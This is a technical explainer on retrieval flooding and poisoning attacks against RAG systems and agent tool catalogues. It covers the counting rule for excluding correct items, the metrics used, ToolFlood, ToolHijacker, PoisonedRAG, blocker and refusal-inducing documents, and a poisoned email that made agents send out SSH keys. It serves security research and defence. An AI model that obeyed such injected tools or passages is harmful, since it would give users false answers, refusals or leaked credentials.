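# Retrieval flooding attacks: crowding correct items out of top-k results

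## How top-k retrieval works and when an item is pushed out

A retrieval flooding attack hides correct information, or a correct tool, from an AI system without deleting or altering it. Many systems built on language models draw on a collection far larger than the model can read at once, such as a document store or a catalogue of software tools. A retriever scores every item in the collection against the current request and passes the model only the k best matches, where k is a small number such as five or ten. The attacker adds items that score well, and if enough of them score higher than the correct item, the correct item falls out of the top k and the model never receives it.

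One such system is an assistant that can call any of several thousand tools and receives the request "What resources should I use to track my learning progress?" Another answers scientific questions and looks up research abstracts before it replies, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Both depend on the same ranking step, which must put a suitable tool on the assistant's list and give the question-answering system an abstract that contains the answer.

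### Scoring a collection against a query

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, gives the standard description of top-k retrieval. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns the query and each document into an embedding, which is a vector of typically several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. A similarity function compares the query's vector with each document's, and the k documents with the highest similarity go to the language model, together with the query and an instruction.

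The usual similarity function is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026), a study of flooding in tool catalogues, scales every vector to length 1 and uses the cosine distance, 1 − u · v, so the most similar item is also the nearest. The retriever applies no minimum score, so only the order matters. A tool with a similarity of 0.55 ranks first in a top-5 list if every other tool scores 0.54 or less, but misses the list if five others score 0.56.

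The older method scores keywords. Its standard form, BM25, adds up a contribution from each query word w that occurs in the document:

score = Σ IDF(w) · f (c + 1) / (f + c (1 − b + b L / L̄))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length, L̄ is the average document length in the collection, and b and c are constants. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight than common ones. The fraction rises with each repetition of a word but levels off, and it discounts long documents because they contain more words by chance. A BM25 retriever finds an abstract that repeats a question's technical terms but misses one that makes the same point in other words, while an embedding retriever can find both.

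Some systems combine the two methods and choose the final list in stages. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested question-answering retrieval on SciFact, a benchmark with 5,183 scientific documents. Their combined retriever merges the top 100 results from BM25 with the top 100 from an embedding method, keeps the best 50 as a candidate pool, and takes the final ten from that pool. A later step, such as a reranker (a slower, more thorough model), can reorder the pool but cannot add a document that was left out.

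The retriever scores a tool's metadata, which consists of its name, description and list of arguments, all written by the tool's publisher. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*, point out that neither the retriever nor the agent can inspect a tool's code, so this metadata is the only evidence for both retrieval and the final choice.

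### Why agents search for tools, and how companies deploy it

An agent with a large catalogue of tools can't practically read all of it before each step. Yeon and colleagues explain that comparing every tool with every request takes too much computation, and that the combined metadata overflows the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The model's choices get worse even before the window is full. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool*, the tool definitions from five common services (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) take up about 55,000 tokens, or word fragments, before the model has done any work, and Claude picks the right tool less reliably once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

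The model starts with a few tools and searches for the rest. As of late 2026, Anthropic lets developers register up to 10,000 searchable tools per request. Claude searches them using either text patterns or BM25. Each search returns at most five tools by default (k = 5), but Claude can ask for any number from 1 to 10,000. Developers can also substitute their own search, such as one based on embeddings. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, turns tool search on by default, again with up to five results. GitHub does the same in the command-line version of its Copilot coding assistant, but only above roughly 30 tools. Below that number, Copilot loads every tool, so none can be pushed out of the results.

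Embedding search is also in everyday use. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) describes how VS Code first used Anthropic's search when running Claude models, then replaced it with a local search that compares the query with a vector for every available tool. The new search can match a request to a tool even if the tool's name and description share no words with the request. AWS offers search by meaning as an option in AgentCore Gateway, its service for connecting agents to tools.

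OpenAI's *Tool search*, the corresponding guide for GPT-5.4 and later models, describes a somewhat different design. Developers can group functions under a shared name and description, which the model uses to choose which groups to load. For a function outside any group, the model's context includes the name and description from the start, and only the argument details are loaded later. The guide sets no fixed k. An attacker who crowds this kind of catalogue may confuse the model, but the correct function's name stays in the context. Caldwell and U describe Copilot's tool search similarly. Tool names and descriptions are visible up front, so if a tool is pushed out of the results and not loaded, the model could presumably still search for it by name. In Anthropic's interface, the context initially holds only the search tool and any tools the developer keeps loaded, which is the closest match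 to the pure top-k setting that most flooding research assumes.

Flooding cannot push out tools that stay loaded, because the retriever never ranks them. Anthropic advises developers to keep their three to five most-used tools loaded for speed. The attack therefore mainly affects the tools that an agent needs only occasionally.

These products also search only the tools that a developer or user has connected, so an attacker needs a way to add tools to that set. One route is a server that offers tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside tools to agents. Caldwell and U note that in VS Code, tools that a connected server adds mid-session become searchable immediately. Jawad and Brunel assume an easier target, public registries where anyone with a free account can publish.

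### The counting rule

How many items does the attacker need? Suppose the correct item has clean rank r, meaning that it stands in place r before the attack. Then r − 1 honest items outrank it. Let m be the number of injected items that score higher than the correct item for this query. The correct item now has r − 1 honest items and m injected items above it, so its new rank is r + m. It leaves a list of length k when r + m is greater than k, which is to say when

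m ≥ k − r + 1.

With k = 5 and r = 2, the attacker needs four items that outrank the correct one to push it out. The attacker needs five if the correct item's clean rank is 1, three if it is 3, and one if it is 5.

Jawad and Brunel publish three lists that illustrate the rule, all with k = 5 and from a catalogue into which they had injected 145 tools. For a request about disposable email addresses, only one injected tool made the list, in third place. The legitimate tools below it each moved down by one, which pushed out mailcheck, previously fifth. For a request about tracking learning progress, injected tools took the first four places. MemoryTool fell from first to fifth but stayed on the list, while CourseTool, previously second, was pushed out. For a request to schedule language study, injected tools took all five places and pushed out every legitimate tool, including MemoryTool, which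 had been first.

The email example applies to any single injected item. With m = 1, the rule gives r ≥ k, so one injected item can push out only the item at rank k. The injected item may still do harm if it is chosen or believed.

An injected tool that scores below the correct one for a given request does not lower the correct tool's rank. In these examples, the attacker's total, called the injection budget, was 145, but m was one, four and five. The total is larger because the attacker wants to satisfy the rule for many requests at once. ToolFlood reduces the number of tools needed by writing each one to match many requests.

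Often several items can satisfy a request. The legitimate tools in the first three places for the email request have nearly identical names and, judging by those names, do much the same job. To keep all of them from the agent, the attacker must push the highest-ranked one out of the top k, and the items that outrank it will also outrank the others. This takes k − r + 1 items, where r is the best rank among the acceptable items. In this case, the attacker needs five. An acceptable item very near the top therefore protects the user by raising the number of items the attacker needs, while additional acceptable items further down don't change that number.

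The derivation assumes that injected items don't change the order of the honest ones. This holds for embeddings and cosine similarity, because an item's score depends only on the item and the query. It may not hold for BM25, because its word weights and average document length come from the whole collection, and a few thousand new documents that repeat a query's words make those words less rare. Sung and colleagues froze these statistics at their clean values to isolate the effect of the added documents. In a live system that recalculates them, the rule still works if r is the correct item's rank among the honest items after the recalculation. The rule holds only approximately for approximate indexes, which large vector databases use for speed, because they occasionally miss an item.

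The attacker needs one more well-placed item for each extra place in the list. If Claude asks for 20 results instead of five, hiding the tool at clean rank 2 takes 19 injected tools instead of four. The same arithmetic applies to a candidate pool, with the pool's length in place of k, so keeping a document at clean rank 2 out of a pool of 50 takes 49 injected documents.

### Exclusion and full domination

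The counting rule describes exclusion: the correct item is no longer on the list. Full domination is a stronger condition, in which the attacker holds every place. Jawad and Brunel express it through distances. Let a(k) be the distance from the query to the k-th nearest attacker item, and b(1) the distance to the nearest honest item of any kind. The attacker holds the whole list exactly when

a(k) < b(1).

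An attacker can push the correct item out of the top k without filling every slot. Suppose the correct item ranks r-th before the attack, with r ≤ k, and is at distance d from the query. Let a(j) be the distance from the query to the j-th closest injected item. The correct item is pushed out when a(k − r + 1) < d, because at least k items are then closer to the query than it is.

In another example with k = 5, the attacker's five nearest tools lie at distances 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.36. The nearest honest tool, which cannot do the job, lies at 0.30, and the correct tool lies at 0.33, so its clean rank is 2. Four attacker tools and the honest tool are nearer, so they fill all five places and push the correct tool out. The attacker does not achieve full domination, which would require a fifth tool nearer than 0.30.

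When the correct item is the nearest honest item, r equals 1 and the two conditions coincide. Otherwise, exclusion is easier. The task fails under either condition, but only full domination gives the attacker control over what happens next, because an agent can then only call an attacker's tool or call nothing. Under mere exclusion, the agent may also call an honest tool that does not fit the task, and a question-answering system may read honest abstracts that do not contain the answer.

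### Measuring an attack

Researchers report several different rates, which can be defined using an invented example with four requests. The list length is five, the attacker has published eight tools in total (the injection budget), and the correct tool ranked second for every request before the attack.

| Request | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 | Agent calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
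| W | honest | correct | honest | honest | honest | correct tool |
| X | attacker | honest | correct | attacker | honest | attacker's tool |
| Y | attacker | attacker | honest | attacker | attacker | attacker's tool |
| Z | attacker | attacker | attacker | attacker | attacker | nothing |

Exposure is the share of requests with at least one attacker item on the list, which is three of four, or 75%. Occupancy is the average share of places that the attacker holds, which is 11 of 20, or 55%. Evidence retention is the share of requests that keep at least one correct item. Requests W and X do, so it is 50%. Researchers normally apply this measure to documents, but it works equally well for tools. The domination rate, which Jawad and Brunel abbreviate TDR, is the share of requests whose lists the attacker fills completely. Only request Z qualifies, so it is 25%.

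The selection rate is the share of requests for which the agent picks an attacker's tool. Here it is 50%, because the agent picked one for requests X and Y. In X, it did so even though the correct tool was on the list. In Z, the attacker controlled the whole list and the agent didn't call any tool, which Jawad and Brunel count as a failed attack even though the user gets no help. In one of their tests, GPT-4o called no tool for 7% of requests under attack, and its selection rate of 84.8% was below the domination rate of 89.4%.

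Exposure can be high even when exclusion is rare. When Sung and colleagues added five poisoned documents for each SciFact query, one query at a time, exposure under BM25 reached 100%, and the poisoned documents took an average of five of the top ten places. Yet 74% of queries still had a correct document in the top ten. Under the counting rule with k = 10, five injected documents can exclude only documents of clean rank 6 or lower, and few queries relied on those for a correct result.

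The attack accounts for only six percentage points of the remaining 26%, because evidence retention was already down to 80% before the poisoned documents were added. Retention under attack therefore means little without the clean baseline, and the same applies to tool retrieval. With no attacker present, GitHub found that when Copilot's model needed a tool, it already had the right one in view 94.5% of the time with embedding-based selection and 69.0% of the time with a fixed default list.

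The term "attack success rate" needs the most care because authors define it differently. Jawad and Brunel use it for the selection rate. In the targeted attacks on question answering that Tran and colleagues survey, the attacker succeeds when the system gives a wrong answer chosen in advance, which requires the system to retrieve the planted text and the model to base its answer on it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, report success against up to 94.4% of queries, but their attack aims to place malicious vectors among the top-k results, regardless of what the model then does with them. Yeon and colleagues instead measure failures, counting every case in which the agent ends up with a tool that does not satisfy the request, no matter who published it.

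Even a single paper can use these terms inconsistently. The abstract of *ToolFlood* gives a success rate of up to 95%, while its list of contributions uses the same 95% for top-k domination. The paper reports the two separately for the larger of its two catalogues, with a domination rate of 91% and selection rates between 94.6% and 96.1%, depending on which model makes the selection.

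## How flooding differs from injecting a single item

A single injected item can push only the last item out of the top-k list, so the correct item is usually still there when the model chooses. The attacker's tool or document must therefore score well enough to make the list, and then get the model to call it, rely on its content or follow its instructions despite the legitimate items alongside it. A flood adds enough high-scoring items to push the correct one off the list, so the attacker's items no longer have to be more convincing than it.

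### Reaching the list and winning

The items in a flood must be more similar to the query than the correct item is, while a single injected item only has to outrank the honest item at rank k. With k = 5, that is the fifth-best honest match.

A single injected item's success rate is how often it reaches the top k multiplied by how often it succeeds once there. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report how often documents were retrieved and how often the model refused for several attacks meant to make GPT-5.2 refuse harmless questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a benchmark built on Wikipedia. One attack, MutedRAG, adds a document that repeats the question and then gives a harmful instruction, to trigger a refusal through the model's safety training. The document reached the top five for 94% of questions but caused refusals for only 5.6%. WDoS, which uses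 a fake safety warning, reached the top five for only 36% of questions but caused refusals for 25%, or about seven in ten of its appearances.

Whether an injected item succeeds also depends on the model that reads it. MutedRAG caused refusals for 74.8% of questions on the older Llama-3-8B. Flooding excludes correct items before the model reads anything, so using a better model does not prevent it.

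### One tool description in two parts

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, built an attack called ToolHijacker around these two tasks. The attacker picks a task, such as checking the weather, and publishes one tool meant to make the agent call it however users phrase the request. The attacker cannot see the catalogue, the retriever, the model, the value of k or the users' actual wording. The attacker therefore tests the attack on a stand-in system, using five invented phrasings and four invented competing tools for each.

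The tool's description has a part R for retrieval, followed by a part S for selection. A language model writes R by summarising what a tool that served the invented phrasings would do, which puts the text close to such requests in the embedding space. A second search generates variants of S, lets the stand-in model choose among the tools, and keeps the variants it chooses most often. Another version edits both parts token by token, using the gradients of the stand-in retriever and model.

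Shi and colleagues tested ten tasks in each of two catalogues, with 100 phrasings per task and k = 5. In ToolBench, which has 9,650 legitimate tools, the single malicious tool appeared in the top-k results for 96.1% of requests, and GPT-4o picked it for 88.2%. In MetaTool, which has 199 tools, the figures were 99.9% and 96.7%.

Removing one part at a time, for a single MetaTool task, showed what each contributes:

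| Description | Exposure | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| R and S | 100% | 99% |
| R only | 100% | 5% |
| S only | 65% | 63% |

A well-matched tool without the persuasive part was always on the list, but GPT-4o almost never chose it. Flooding can work with items like this because it removes the alternatives.

Another test varied the competition on a task that five legitimate tools could do. When the attacker had rehearsed against only one competitor, the selection rate fell by 16 percentage points as the retrieved list grew from one tool to five and included more of the legitimate ones. The token-editing version's rate fell by 50 points. Rehearsing against four competitors largely removed this weakness. Publishing a second malicious tool also reduced it, raising the selection rate of the attack rehearsed against one competitor by 24 points at k = 5.

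Defences that look for suspicious text did badly. Shi and colleagues tested two models trained to ignore instructions found in data, and both still selected the attacker's tool between 84.6% and 99.6% of the time. None of the four detectors they tested caught any of the malicious descriptions written without gradient-based optimisation, which read like ordinary tool descriptions. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the selection rates may not hold for current agents.

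### Documents that cause refusals or false answers

The same two-part design works for documents. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes "blocker" documents, which make a system decline a question it would otherwise answer. A business might use one to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary.

The first part of the blocker document, which gets it retrieved, is the question itself. This put the document in the top five for over 97% of questions, and it never appeared for the other questions tested. The second part is a string of 50 tokens. At each step the attacker tries 32 replacements for one token, puts the question to the live system each time, and keeps the version that produces the reply closest to a refusal. The attacker must therefore know the exact question and be able to edit the document and query the system repeatedly. When Li, Wang and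 colleagues reran the attack, it took an average of 3,913 model calls per question.

Blockers kept the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had answered when clean, depending on the model, the retriever, the dataset and the type of refusal. They transferred poorly between models, and a blocker tuned on one of the six models stopped at most 19% of questions on another.

With k = 5, a single blocker document leaves four honest documents in the results. Shafran and colleagues found that the blocker's content caused the refusals, not the loss of the document it replaced. They also tested a handwritten text from an earlier attack, BadRAG, which states that all the retrieved material is private. BadRAG needs enough documents with this text to dominate the list, and a single one had no effect. A message too weak to cause refusals alongside mostly honest documents may therefore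 still work when it fills most of the results.

The attack in *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) aims to produce a false answer instead of a refusal. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the question, its correct answer and the false answer to promote, but has no access to the system. The attacker adds one passage of at most 100 words, with the question placed in front to help retrieval. The passage states the false answer, uses the question's key terms, names the correct answer but dismisses it as an old mistake, and ends by citing an official record. In the paper's example, about the number of episodes in a television season, the passage attributes the correct count of 23 to counting a two-part finale once.

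The false answer appeared in 86% to 94% of Mistral-7B's replies across three benchmarks, but in 31% to 44% of GPT-5.5's. These rates may be somewhat high because they include replies that mention the false answer only to reject it. Removing the denial lowered the success rate by an average of 17.1 points across four models, while removing the question's key terms, which mainly help retrieval, lowered it by about ten. Some single-passage attacks still work well on newer models. CorruptRAG-AK, which presents the correct answer as out of date, succeeded on GPT-5.5 for 69% to 91% of questions.

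Some defences rely on unpoisoned passages remaining in the retrieved results. RobustRAG answers from separate groups of passages and combines the answers by vote, which cut DenialRAG's success rate against Mistral-7B on NQ from 89% to 17%. One poisoned passage can control at most one group, but a flood could control enough groups to decide the vote. AstuteRAG has the model check the passages against what it learned in training, which cut the success rate against GPT-5.2 from 69% to 8%. This check could still help against a flood, but only for questions the model can answer without retrieval.

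### Getting one passage retrieved for 21 cents

Many studies of malicious documents assume that the model will see the document. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested that assumption on 11 public document collections. A malicious instruction added with no further work never reached the top five results for ordinary queries.

Their remedy is a short "trigger fragment", ten tokens by default, placed in front of whatever text the attacker wants the model to read. To find it, the attacker:

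1. starts with every token equally likely at each of the ten positions;
2. draws 5,000 random fragments and measures how similar the query is to each fragment joined to the malicious text;
3. keeps the best fifth and makes their tokens more likely in the next draw;
4. repeats this for 30 rounds and uses the best fragment found.

This takes up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model. It costs about $0.21 per query with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small or Voyage's voyage-3.5-lite, and at most $0.76 with a more expensive model from Alibaba. The attacker needs to know the query and have ordinary paid access to the embedding model, but never sees the collection.

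In seven of the 11 collections, fragments of five to ten tokens put the passage in the top five for nearly every query. MS MARCO (web pages) and ArguAna (debating arguments) were harder, and the attack needed about 15 tokens to exceed 80% success on them. Collection size made no visible difference, since FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, was among the easy ones. Success depended on the similarity of the fifth-ranked honest document, the threshold s(k) defined above. In MS MARCO, this similarity averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed.

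The fragment also has to suit the embedding model. A fragment built for a small Qwen model reached the list only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's embeddings.

In one test by Chang and colleagues, a single poisoned email led agents running on GPT-4o to send out the user's SSH keys, which are login credentials, in about 80% of trials. The user had only asked for a summary of emails on a common subject.

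At these prices, the two kinds of attack differ little in cost. Five optimised passages for one question would cost about a dollar. They would flood the results only if they all outranked the correct document, a stricter condition than reaching the top five.

### PoisonedRAG, between the two

PoisonedRAG, which Zou, Geng and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025, has features of both flooding and single-item injection. The attacker adds five passages for each target question, all promoting the same false answer. Each passage has one part that gets it retrieved and another that persuades the model to give the false answer. In the version that needs no access to the retriever, the retrieval part is the question itself. Another version uses the retriever's gradients to improve that part. A language model writes the persuasive part, about 30 words long, and rewrites it up to ten times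 until a test model gives the false answer.

PoisonedRAG uses five passages to persuade the model, but five is also the number needed to exclude a correct document at clean rank 1 when k = 5. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the attack and measured both its success and how well its passages were retrieved. It produced the false answer for 62% of questions on NQ and 81% on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions combine facts from several articles. Its retrieval F1 score was 0.96 on NQ and 1.00 on HotpotQA. F1 can equal 1 only if every retrieved passage is poisoned, so on HotpotQA poisoned passages filled practically all of the top-k results.

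Zhang and colleagues then expanded each collection with more documents containing the correct answers. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% on NQ and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA, while its retrieval score fell to about 0.5 on both. The attacker had lost roughly half the retrieved places, and correct evidence was being retrieved again. CorruptRAG-AK's retrieval score on NQ fell even further, from 0.95 to 0.40, but the attack still succeeded for 50% of questions, down from 88%. Its wording was evidently more effective than PoisonedRAG's when correct evidence was also retrieved.

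### Putting the correct documents back

That experiment cannot isolate the effect of exclusion because the added documents also displaced attacker documents. In a cleaner test, Li, Wang and colleagues kept the attacker's documents on the list and added every correct document that the search had missed. The attack's success rate should then fall sharply if it works by exclusion, but largely hold if it works by persuasion.

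The TabooRAG attack uses one document per question. The document connects the question's subject to an invented legal or safety restriction, so that the model's safety training leads it to refuse. The attacker tunes the text on a stand-in system and never contacts the target. The TabooRAG paper compares this attack with PoisonedRAG and AuthChain, both adapted to cause refusals instead of false answers. AuthChain supports a claim with fabricated evidence and authority. The table gives refusal rates for GPT-5.2 on NQ questions that it answered without an attack.

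| Attack | Documents added per question | Refusals with the normal top five | Refusals with all correct documents included |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 5 | 42.8% | 3.7% |
| AuthChain, adapted | 1 | 26.1% | 19.4% |
| Blocker document | 1 | 21.5% | 10.2% |
| WDoS | 1 | 25.0% | 23.1% |
| TabooRAG | 1 | 76.3% | 77.8% |

On GPT-5.2, PoisonedRAG lost more than 90% of its effect, and the refusal rate it caused on the other eight models tested also fell, to between 4% and 12%. TabooRAG lost none of its effect on GPT-5.2, which kept refusing even though the answer was in its context, and lost between 3 and 12 points on the other models.

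The fall in PoisonedRAG's success is probably an upper limit on the harm from exclusion. The researchers added correct documents to the five retrieved, including any that the search would have missed even without an attack, so the model had more good evidence than usual. This may explain why the blocker's rate also halved, even though one document can push out only one other. Under the system's instructions, the model had to reply "I don't know" if it found no answer, and such replies counted as refusals. A list of five useless passages would therefore produce a refusal without persuading the model of anything.

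Li, Wang and colleagues checked this possibility for TabooRAG by removing the instruction and rerunning 212 cases in which the model had replied "I don't know". This time, the model explicitly refused in 206 of them. That fits persuasion, since a model that merely lacked evidence would have had no reason to refuse.

A flood needs more items when the list is longer, but a single persuasive item may get in more easily. TabooRAG's success generally rose as k went from 1 to 10, because its document reached the list more often. ToolHijacker's exposure rose from 89% at k = 1 to 100% once k exceeded 3.

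The table compares the pure form of each attack. PoisonedRAG belongs in the flooding column when its passages fill the top-k list and in the single-item column when correct evidence remains in the list.

| | Single-item injection | Flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Items needed | One per task or question | At least k − r + 1 well-placed items per query to exclude the correct item, or k for full domination; one item may serve many queries |
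| Knowledge needed | The task or question, and what will sway the model, learned from a stand-in or from the live system | Usually the likely queries and roughly how the retriever scores text; little about the model if exclusion is the only aim |
| What the model still sees | Usually the correct item, beside the attacker's | No correct item; under full domination, only the attacker's items |
| Visible symptoms | A wrong tool, false answer or refusal even though the retrieval log contains the correct item | Several attacker items high in the log and the correct item missing; the model may use a poor substitute, call no tool or reply that it doesn't know |
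| Defences that can apply | Screening for injected instructions, comparing or voting across retrieved items, checking against the model's own knowledge | Longer lists or candidate pools, rules that require varied results, limits on each publisher, keeping essential tools loaded |

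## Flooding a tool catalogue with tools that each match many queries

Requests for the same kind of task have similar embeddings, so one tool description with an embedding close to theirs can rank high for many of them. This reduces the number of tools an attacker needs. If each tool matched only one request, filling the list for 100 different requests with k = 5 would take 500 tools. ToolFlood, an attack by Jawad and Brunel that uses this similarity, has a language model write thousands of candidate tools and then picks a small set that fills as many lists as possible.

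### What the attacker controls and knows

The attacker can add up to B tools to a catalogue and write their names and descriptions. The attacker cannot change the honest tools, the retriever or the agent, and never sees what the retriever returns. Jawad and Brunel limit their claims to open catalogues.

Since the real retriever is hidden, the attacker measures distances with a substitute, which can be any public embedding model. The attack transfers to the real retriever to the extent that both models place the same texts close together.

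The attacker needs to know what users ask for, but not their exact wording. ToolFlood starts from a sample of realistic requests for each task it targets, 100 per task in the experiments. The injected tools don't have to work in these tests, which stop once the agent has chosen a tool.

### Coverage and quota

The attacker can't check the condition for full domination without knowing how the real retriever scores the catalogue's tools, so ToolFlood aims for coverage instead. A tool *covers* a query if the cosine distance between them, measured in the substitute model, is at most a threshold δ. If δ is small enough that legitimate tools seldom come that close to a query, k attacker tools that cover the query will usually fill its top-k results.

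Let N(q) be the number of injected tools that cover query q. The attacker looks for a set of at most B tools that maximises

Σ min(r, N(q)),

where the sum runs over the sample queries and r is a quota. Setting r = k means that a query earns full credit once it has enough covering tools to fill its list. Further tools near that query earn nothing, which steers the budget towards queries that still need it.

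The formula gives the first attacker tool near a query the same credit as the fifth, although the attacker dominates the list only once the fifth is in place. An attacker who runs out of budget may therefore leave many queries with three or four attacker tools each and dominate few lists. By the counting rule, those three or four tools still push out correct tools that ranked second or third.

### Writing candidates and choosing among them

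In the first phase, ToolFlood draws 20 of the 100 sample queries at random and asks GPT-4o-mini for ten tools, each relevant to all 20. It repeats this 1,000 times, producing 10,000 candidates. Because each tool has to suit all 20 queries, the model tends to describe what the queries have in common, and the description's embedding tends to land among theirs.

The second phase chooses from this pool greedily. At each step, the algorithm adds the remaining candidate that covers the most queries still below quota. It stops when every query has reached the quota, the budget runs out, or no remaining candidate covers a query below quota.

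For example, suppose there are four queries and a quota of 2. Tool A covers queries 1, 2 and 3, tool B covers 1 and 2, tool C covers 3 and 4, and tool D covers 2 and 4.

| Step | Tool added | Queries below quota that it covers | Covering tools for queries 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | B | 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | C | 3, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| 4 | D | 4 | 2, 3, 2, 2 |

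After the first step, B, C and D tie with two queries each, and the table puts B first. When D is considered, query 2 has already met its quota, so D counts only towards query 4. Four tools saturate all four queries, compared with the eight needed if each tool matched a single query.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. For objectives of this type, however, a classical theorem guarantees that the greedy choice reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best score available from the same candidates. This bound on the score doesn't guarantee any particular number of dominated lists.

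Jawad and Brunel report that building an attack set for one benchmark costs about 26 cents in API fees and takes about ten minutes on a laptop without a graphics processor.

### What the theory guarantees

Jawad and Brunel prove that the first phase eventually produces enough material. They assume that whenever a query is in the sample shown to the model, each tool the model writes has at least some fixed chance p of covering it. If the attacker makes I calls, gets g tools from each and shows the model a share s of the queries each time, the expected number of candidates covering a given query is at least

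μ = I × g × s × p.

The chance that the query has fewer than r covering candidates is then at most exp(−(μ − r)² / 2μ) when μ exceeds r, and this bound falls to zero as I grows. Summing these bounds over a finite set of queries shows that all of them reach the quota with probability approaching 1.

The paper's settings are I = 1,000, g = 10 and s = 0.2. Even if p were 1%, a query would have an average of 20 covering candidates, and the chance of fewer than five would be below one in 10,000.

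The proof treats all I × g tools as independent trials, but the ten tools from one call share a sample, so a query missing from that sample is missing for all ten. The number of covering tools therefore varies more than the proof allows. The limit still holds, and with 1,000 calls the difference is small. The assumption about p matters more. If the model never generates anything within δ of an unusual request, p is zero for that request and further calls won't help. The theorem also doesn't establish how many tools the attacker must publish, since it describes the pool and not the selection from it.

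A second result links coverage to domination. Let α be the share of queries that have an honest tool within δ. If a query has k attacker tools within δ and no honest one, the attacker dominates its list. Treating these two conditions as independent gives

domination rate ≥ Pr[a(k) ≤ δ] × (1 − α),

where a(k) is again the distance to the k-th nearest attacker tool. Jawad and Brunel defend independence on the grounds that the attacker writes tools without looking at the honest ones.

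That defence is incomplete, because both distances start from the same query. A plainly worded request is likely to have both attacker tools and honest tools nearby, while an odd one may be far from both. The queries the attacker covers will then have an honest tool close by more often than chance would suggest, so the product will overstate the domination rate. In the paper's own figures, the average distance from a request to the nearest honest tool varies by topic, from 0.36 for email validation to 0.54 for recipes and food.

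A weaker bound needs no independence at all:

domination rate ≥ Pr[a(k) ≤ δ] − α.

If the attacker covers 95% of queries and α is 5%, the first formula gives 90.25% and the second 90%. With 80% and 20%, they give 64% and 60%, and with 60% and 40%, they give 36% and 20%. So the assumption hardly matters when the attack is strong, but it is misleading when coverage is poor or δ is too loose. Either way, the bound applies to the embedding space in which the attacker measured the distances, and only experiments can show how well it holds for a different retriever.

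### Results on two catalogues

The main test used ToolBench, with 11,759 legitimate tools, and MetaTool, with 199. Jawad and Brunel defined ten tasks in each, such as validating email addresses, sending text messages and checking air quality, with 150 requests per task. ToolFlood used 100 of each task's requests to write and select tools, and the other 50 were used only for testing. The retriever was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small with k = 5, and the selector was GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini.

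| Catalogue | Attack | Tools added | Domination rate | Selection rate, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Random tools | 200 | 0% | 0.2–1% |
| ToolBench | PoisonedRAG, adapted | 100 | 82% | 90.9–92.0% |
| ToolBench | ToolFlood | 145 | 91% | 94.6–96.1% |
| MetaTool | Random tools | 200 | 1.6% | 3.8–4.6% |
| MetaTool | PoisonedRAG, adapted | 100 | 95% | 98.1–98.3% |
| MetaTool | ToolFlood | 171 | 97.2% | 99.0–99.6% |

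Adding many tools has almost no effect on its own. The random attack doubled the size of MetaTool with normal-looking tools that targeted no particular request, and the agents picked one of them less than 5% of the time.

The 145 tools amount to 1.2% of ToolBench, but 145 seems to be the average for a single task. The adapted PoisonedRAG attack writes one tool for each sample query, and its budget of 100 tools matches the 100 sample queries of one task. If so, flooding all ten tasks would take roughly 1,450 tools, or 12% of the catalogue.

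Each PoisonedRAG tool description opens with its target query, as in the original attack, so each tool is designed for one request. Yet 100 such tools dominated 82% of the lists for requests that weren't used to write them, which is possible only because a tool written for one request also ranks high for similar ones. When Jawad and Brunel ran ToolFlood with 100 tools in a separate test, it dominated 89.4%, about seven points more. On MetaTool, PoisonedRAG came within about two points of ToolFlood while using 71 fewer tools. The greedy selection helps, but most of the attack's power seems to come from the similarity of requests within a task. ToolFlood's descriptions also read like those of real tools, whereas a description that opens with a user's question would be easy to filter out.

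With 100 tools, GPT-4o usually chose an honest tool when the list contained one. It picked an attacker's tool for 84.8% of requests and no tool for 7.0%, which leaves 8.2% for which it picked an honest tool. Those choices must all come from the 10.6% of lists that the attacker didn't fully control, so GPT-4o chose an honest tool from at least three-quarters of those lists. GPT-4o-mini was easier to mislead. When a rule requiring varied results cut the domination rate to 44.8%, it still picked the attacker's tools for 91% of requests.

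### What a single optimised tool can do

Several earlier attacks rewrite one tool's metadata so that the agent chooses it even though the alternatives are still visible.

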